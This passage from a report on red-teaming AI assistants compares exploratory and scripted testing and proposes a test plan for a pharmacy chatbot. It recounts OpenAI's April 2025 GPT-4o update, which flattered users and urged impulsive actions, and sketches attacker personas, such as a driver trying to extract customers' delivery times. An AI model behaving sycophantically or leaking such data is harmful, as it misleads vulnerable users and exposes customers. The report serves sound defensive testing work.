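Severity scores are also imprecise. When two of the study's 27 clinicians rated the same exchange, their scores had a correlation of only 0.41, slightly lower than the 0.49 between a clinician and the judge model. When Weilnhammer and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of Claude models to play the users and judge the replies, the average score of the safest chatbot rose from 1.02 to 1.9. An experimenter comparing assigned roles with free exploration would therefore need to use the same judges for both and have several people grade each failure.

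## What does free exploration find that assigned work misses?

Software testers have a version of free exploration called exploratory testing, in which the tester uses the result of each test to decide what to try next. The main alternative is to write test cases in advance, each listing the steps and the expected result, and then work through them. Researchers have compared the two approaches in three experiments on jEdit, a text editor in which they had planted extra defects.

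### Exploring a text editor

In 2007, Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius had 79 students test jEdit in two 90-minute sessions. The students explored in one session and followed test cases they had written beforehand in the other. Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated the experiment with 51 new students and no time limit in *Are Test Cases Needed?* (2013). In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (2014), Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues gave 46 students and 24 practitioners one 90-minute session each. Half explored, while the other half had to both write and use their test cases in that time.

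| Experiment | Defects per person, exploring | Defects per person, test cases | Hours, exploring | Hours, writing and using test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 7.04 | 6.37 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 2013 | 5.47 | 6.06 | 4.6 | 19.5 |
| 2014 | 8.34 | 1.83 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the first two experiments, the difference in defects found could be due to chance (p = 0.088 and 0.093), but test cases took more than four times as long.

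A company could spend that time on more testers. In the 2013 experiment, the features each student explored contained about 24 known defects on average, and the student found 23% of them. Four explorers would together take about as long as one person with test cases, who found 25%. If the four worked independently, they would find about 65% between them (1 − 0.77⁴). Real explorers' findings would overlap more than that, but the four would probably still find more than the one person with test cases. Test cases look better if the company will reuse them every time the software changes.

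Exploration found few defects that test cases missed. The 2013 students found 46 different defects in total, 40 of them by exploring and 44 with test cases. Only two came from exploration alone, compared with six from test cases alone.

The 2014 result looks much better for exploration, but probably mainly because of the time limit. Students in the 2007 experiment had spent about seven hours writing test cases, so part of a 90-minute session was probably too short to do it well. The 2014 explorers also seemed to find more serious defects. About 45% of the defects they found were severe or critical, compared with 26% for people using test cases. In 2013, when students had enough time, the figures were 40% and 39%. A red team with one afternoon works under conditions closer to those of 2014, while a team with a month is closer to those of 2013.

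Test cases also led to more false reports in the first two experiments, meaning duplicates, reports that nobody could understand, and reports of defects that didn't exist. In 2013, students averaged 2.90 false reports with test cases and 1.84 when exploring (p = 0.006). Itkonen and Mäntylä suspect that people following test cases report each unexpected result separately without working out what it means. Afzal and colleagues found no significant difference. They give totals of 27 false reports from explorers and 44 from people using test cases, but their breakdown by students and practitioners adds up to 44 for each method.

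Nearly all the 2013 students used their test cases before exploring, so practice may have helped them explore. Itkonen also worked on all three experiments, so an independent one would be useful.

The explorers weren't fully free. In the 2013 study, they had a list of features to test, an instruction to take a typical user's viewpoint and some advice on techniques. They were therefore assigned a target and, loosely, a stakeholder's perspective, but no fixed steps. The experiments are evidence against writing out every step in advance when time is short. They provide little evidence about assigned roles, since a tester playing a fraudster can also choose each question after reading the last answer.

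### How a free tester follows a surprise

Suppose a tester asks the pharmacy's assistant how much ibuprofen to give a child who weighs 14 kilograms, and gets a correct answer. Later in the same chat, the tester mentions a headache and asks what to take, and the assistant suggests a tiny dose. The mistake is fairly harmless but odd, and the tester guesses that the assistant is still using the child's weight. The tester starts a new chat and asks about an adult first and a child second. This time the assistant recommends an adult's dose for the child.

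The tester thought of the last test only because the previous answer was strange. A tester following a script that opens a new chat for every medicine would never see the problem. Someone assigned to the order look-up might notice the tiny dose and move on, because doses are a colleague's job. A tester playing a fraudster has no reason to care about a dose that is too small.

Boundaries like these clearly mattered in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, where about half of the free agents' findings lay outside the assigned areas.

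Free exploration also has drawbacks. Some of the students exploring jEdit felt lost because they didn't know what to test next, and many found that keeping notes interrupted their work. In 2013, students who explored for longer didn't find more defects (r = 0.03), while students who spent longer running their test cases did (r = 0.45). The slower explorers may have been less skilled, but it's also possible that giving the same person more hours to explore achieves little.

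### The ChatGPT update that "felt" slightly off

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw clear signs of trouble by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

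The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Experts also tested the model by simply talking to it, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

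Loosely directed testers had therefore noticed something that the formal tests missed. But OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Yet the company had no test for it before launch, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. Testers told simply to "see whether it agrees too much" might have identified the problem more clearly than free exploration did. A tester playing someone angry or manic might have done so too, given how much vulnerable users affected chatbots' behaviour in the mental health study.

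Twitter's photo cropping was similar. The company tested for racial bias before launch, and users still found some. In both cases, the company knew about the kind of failure but had no test for it, or too weak a test, so neither case shows free testers discovering a kind of failure that nobody had thought of.

The ChatGPT testers also hadn't worked out what was wrong, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. It is hard to delay a launch over a vague feeling when the measurements look good. Turning the feeling into a test straight away could make it easier to act on. For example, testers could describe twenty bad plans to the old and new versions and count how often each version encouraged them. We don't know how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, so we can't tell from this episode how reliable their unease is.

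In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy together. One of them rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Testers who each examined only one change could all have approved their part, which is another argument against dividing the work too strictly.

### Charters that leave the steps open

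A test charter gives a tester a mission for one session and lets the tester choose the steps. *Session-Based Test Management* (Bach, 2000) describes a team that worked in uninterrupted sessions of about 90 minutes, each with its own charter. One charter asked the tester to "Analyze MapMaker's View menu functionality and report on areas of potential risk." A charter for the pharmacy might be "Find out how the assistant uses what customers have told it about their families, and report anything that could lead to a wrong dose."

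Bach's team encouraged testers to leave their charter if they found an important problem elsewhere, and had them record how much of their time this took. If a tester spent nearly the whole session on something else, the manager rewrote the charter to match and saved the original for another session. The manager discussed each session with the tester afterwards. When the team tried skipping these discussions, the written reports got worse. This is one team's experience, with no comparison group.

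How much freedom a charter leaves is a matter of degree. Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues (2017), in *Exploratory Testing*, distinguish five levels, which the pharmacy could apply to children's medicines like this:

1. **Freestyle:** The tester gets the assistant and no further instructions.
2. **High exploration:** The tester also gets a goal, such as checking that the assistant gives safe advice about children's medicines.
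3. **Medium exploration:** The charter adds priorities or known risks, such as liquid medicines and last month's complaints.
4. **Low exploration:** The charter lists the steps, but the tester chooses which medicines and ages to use.
5. **Fully scripted:** The charter also gives the exact medicines and ages.

A tester could play a worried parent at any of these levels, so assigning a role and restricting a tester's freedom are separate decisions.

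Ghazi and colleagues discussed the levels with 20 people at four companies in Sweden. The participants generally thought the freer levels were better for finding serious and unknown defects, but worse for tracking coverage and checking legal requirements. One said that "every time we get new people in the team, we find new defects", which supports rotating testers as much as giving them freedom. Some thought beginners would struggle without a script. These are opinions from people who hadn't used all five levels in their own work. *Checklists to Support Test Charter Design in Exploratory Testing* (2017) also notes that there is little evidence on how to write a good charter.

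### Using cards to choose the personas

The Software Engineering Institute's hybrid method starts with a broad search and uses it to decide which attacker personas to create. It combines Security Cards, which had produced the most types of threat in the Institute's comparison, with personas, which had produced the most consistent results. Mead describes five steps:

1. The team identifies the system, its purpose and what needs protecting.
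2. Users, developers and security experts read cards about possible harms and about attackers' motives, resources and methods. They sort the cards by relevance and risk, then list who might attack and how. Nobody excludes an idea yet, however unlikely it seems.
3. The team drops any attacker who is implausible or has no realistic way to attack, and writes down what each of the others would do.
4. For each threat, the team records the attacker, purpose, target, action, result and severity.
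5. The team carries out a formal risk assessment.

At the pharmacy, a card about inside knowledge might remind someone that delivery drivers know which homes receive strong painkillers. The team could then create a dishonest driver who tries to get the assistant to reveal when a customer's next delivery is due. A team that began with a fraudster might have considered only forged prescriptions. Under this method, the team also finds or invents a persona for every attack it lists, so it needn't drop an idea that fits none of the existing personas.

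The third step could still discard important ideas. Mead suggests checking the discarded ideas against a list of known threats to see whether any were real. A red team can often try them on the assistant instead.

There is very little evidence that the hybrid finds more than its parts do. Mead (2021), in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*, reports that the Software Engineering Institute tried it on a small example and then on one medium-size project. The project's managers had the method adapted to their interests, and the results allowed no general conclusions. The Institute recommended no method over another in its 2018 survey of threat modelling, which includes the hybrid.

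### What AI companies have published

AI companies that describe several rounds of testing tend to put open-ended work first, as Microsoft's guide recommends. In a 2024 survey of six exercises, Feffer and colleagues found that Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 used early rounds to choose risks for later ones. The other four had only one round, so an unexpected finding couldn't lead to a new assignment within the same exercise. Google DeepMind's researchers used a similar order for image generators, starting with attacks by people and then expanding them automatically. Anthropic instead ran its free and assigned searches separately, and each found vulnerabilities that the other missed.

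In its 2025 account, OpenAI says its review includes both fixed tests and expert conversations with the model. For its most advanced models and risky new products, the company also uses red teams to test for known harms and look for new ones. After the sycophancy episode, it promised to add tests for sycophancy and to sometimes offer an early version to users willing to give feedback. It also committed to blocking a launch based on testers' impressions, even when the measurements look good. This last commitment matters most here, because free exploration is of little use if the company overrules concerns it can't yet measure. OpenAI didn't explain how strong an impression would have to be to block a launch, or how many hours its experts spend with a model.

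None of these accounts compares starting with open-ended testing to starting with assignments. Itkonen and Mäntylä also suggest exploring first to find most defects and then using more rigorous methods to find the rest, but they present this as an idea for future research.

### A plan for the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacy can now afford three testers for four days. Bach expected each tester to complete about three 90-minute sessions on a typical day, with the rest of the day going to meetings, email and other work. That gives the pharmacy about 36 sessions, or 54 hours of testing.

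| Phase | Sessions | Hours | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: free exploration | 9 | 13.5 | Find anything the assistant shouldn't be doing |
| Days 2 and 3: targets | 12 | 18 | Examine one feature or harm, without playing a character |
| Days 2 and 3: roles | 6 | 9 | Play the fraudster, the delivery driver or the worried parent |
| Day 4: reserve | 9 | 13.5 | Depends on the results so far |

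On day 1, the testers work separately and don't read one another's notes, so that one person's first success doesn't set the direction for everyone. That evening, they group the failures by cause, and a pharmacist grades their severity. The testers then write charters for the next two days. Some charters follow up the most serious or puzzling results, and the rest cover features that nobody has tested yet. The team uses cards to choose its attackers, and two different testers play each role.

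Testers reserve the last 15 minutes of every session on days 2 and 3, a total of 4.5 hours, for anything interesting they noticed outside their charter or role. A tester who finds something urgent can switch to it immediately.

The jEdit experiments support the plan's choice to let testers decide their steps as they go when time is short. The uneven attention to DEF CON's challenges supports making someone responsible for each neglected target. The plan gives roles fewer sessions than targets because the evidence for roles is weaker. The exact split is a judgement, as are the 15 minutes, the use of cards and the length of each phase.

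Starting with free exploration is also a judgement call and could backfire. Testers may keep returning to what they found on day 1, just as people who saw sample toys copied the samples' features. The pharmacy could check for this by having a second team start with the assignments.

Day 4 consists of three rounds, in each of which all three testers complete one session. The pharmacy can use the following rule, which is also untested, to decide what they do:

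1. In the first round, one tester explores freely, one takes a target and one plays a role.
2. After each round, the testers count the failure modes that no earlier session had found. The arrangement with the most gets two of the next three sessions, and the runner-up gets the other.
3. If the pharmacist grades a new failure as severe, one session in the next round goes to investigating it, whatever the counts.
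4. If a whole round finds nothing new, the testers stop searching and use the remaining sessions to check any fixes the developers have made.

For example, suppose that in the first round the free explorer finds two new failure modes, the tester examining the order look-up finds one, and the tester playing a fraudster finds none. None of the failures is severe. In the second round, two testers explore freely and one continues with the order look-up. If only the order look-up tester finds anything new, two testers work on the order look-up in the third round.

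The first round is necessary because almost every failure was new on day 1, so counts from that day would give free exploration an unfair advantage. The testers should also swap arrangements between rounds so that one unusually good tester doesn't decide the result. Even so, luck will strongly affect such small counts.

An empty round is weak evidence that few failures remain. If each session still had a 50% chance of finding something new, and the sessions were independent, all three would find nothing one time in eight. A pharmacy that wants more certainty could wait for two empty rounds in a row, which would happen one time in 64 under the same assumptions.
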